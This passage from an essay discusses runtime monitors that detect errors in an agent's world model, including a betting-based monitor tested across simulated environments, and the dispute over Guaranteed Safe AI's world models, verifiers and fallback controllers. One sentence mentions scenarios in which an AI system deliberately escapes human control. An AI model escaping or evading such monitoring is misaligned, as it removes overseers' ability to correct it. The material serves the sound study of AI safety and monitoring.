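The design with separate estimates is slow because it has to learn about the wind again in every cell. The design that uses only the model's probabilities learns faster, but it can't distinguish left from right. It detects the wind only because 90% of moves go left, where 55% succeed. This brings the overall success rate to 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 95% = 59%, which is below the model's range.

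If the agent moves left and right equally often, this monitor can't detect the model's errors. The overall success rate is then (55% + 95%) / 2 = 75%, the middle of the model's range. The model is wrong about every move, but the errors cancel out in the overall rate, which is the only number the monitor uses. A monitor that uses the agent's position can still detect them.

The new monitor by Kurečka and colleagues runs 300 differently weighted bets in parallel and averages their wealth, so the most successful bets soon dominate the average. They tested it in 925 cases across 23 simulated environments, running each case 300 times for 10,000 steps. Where the model was correct, the false alarm rate always stayed below 5%. Where the model was wrong, a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the design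 based on the model's probabilities and 21.5% for the one with separate estimates.

In the grid environments, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of errors the monitor detected. Coordinates helped because the missing factor was wind. Better information can therefore matter as much as better statistics, but someone has to guess which information will reveal the error.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

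In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose developing such proofs for AI systems in general. In their approach, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence in highly capable systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after the tests.

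Their definition addresses the problem of an open world by requiring the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. One of their examples is a household robot that has to help people without harming them. In this short sketch, the world model covers the layouts of homes, the robot's tasks and the constraints on the robot, but not the objects in the home or what might happen when the robot pushes them.

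The main objection is that nobody can write a world model that meets the requirement. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the program, quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that safety proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about a simplified representation of it. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that the software would run as designed but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson adds that a proof about the real world would need detailed data about the world's initial state.

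Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01%, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The arithmetic is sound, but designers still have to supply ε, and for the error caused by unknown objects they have no better way to find it than they had to find γ.

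Another reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. This is somewhat persuasive for the scenarios that most concern Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI system deliberately escapes human control. It doesn't apply to accidents, because the tidying robot can burn down a house as a result of having a poor model of battery packs.

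Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because someone who reads "every object is glass or cardboard" can notice that it is false, whereas the same assumption is hard to find in a neural network's weights.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the model must be correct but need not be precise. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means that it includes everything that can happen and possibly more. If the model turns out to be wrong, a monitor detects the deviation and the system switches to a more cautious policy.

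One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The commenter also wrote that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. In another comment, a reader asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a proof would need to rule out manipulation by an AI system.

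The remark about monitoring goes too far. These guarantees are conditional, so it makes sense to check the conditions, as ModelPlex does. But the critics have the stronger case about overapproximation in an open environment. A model can allow for any battery temperature only if it has a variable for that temperature. To cover objects nobody has listed, it would have to allow for any unfamiliar object causing any kind of harm when the robot pushes it. The robot would then leave the porcelain bowl alone, which would barely affect its tidying. But it could no longer tidy if it also had to leave every cardboard box alone, as it would because a battery pack can have the same features.

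The program is more convincing where designers control what the system can encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials and DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain pathogens. For self-driving cars, they propose a full specification within listed traffic scenarios and a smaller set of core rules outside them. Monitors would check whether the assumptions about the surroundings still hold and, if not, switch control to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. This is a sensible design for an open environment, but it works only if the monitors can detect the problem before harm occurs and the backup is safe in the new situation. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had no backup that was safe in its situation.

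*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests that the verifier prove only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety from wherever the next couple of steps lead. Short forecasts are easier to get right, and this works well for a car that can still brake. But a crushed battery pack may not catch fire until hours later. Two steps after the push, the robot can still stop and back away, so the verifier would approve the push unless the model already included the fact that crushing a battery can't be undone.
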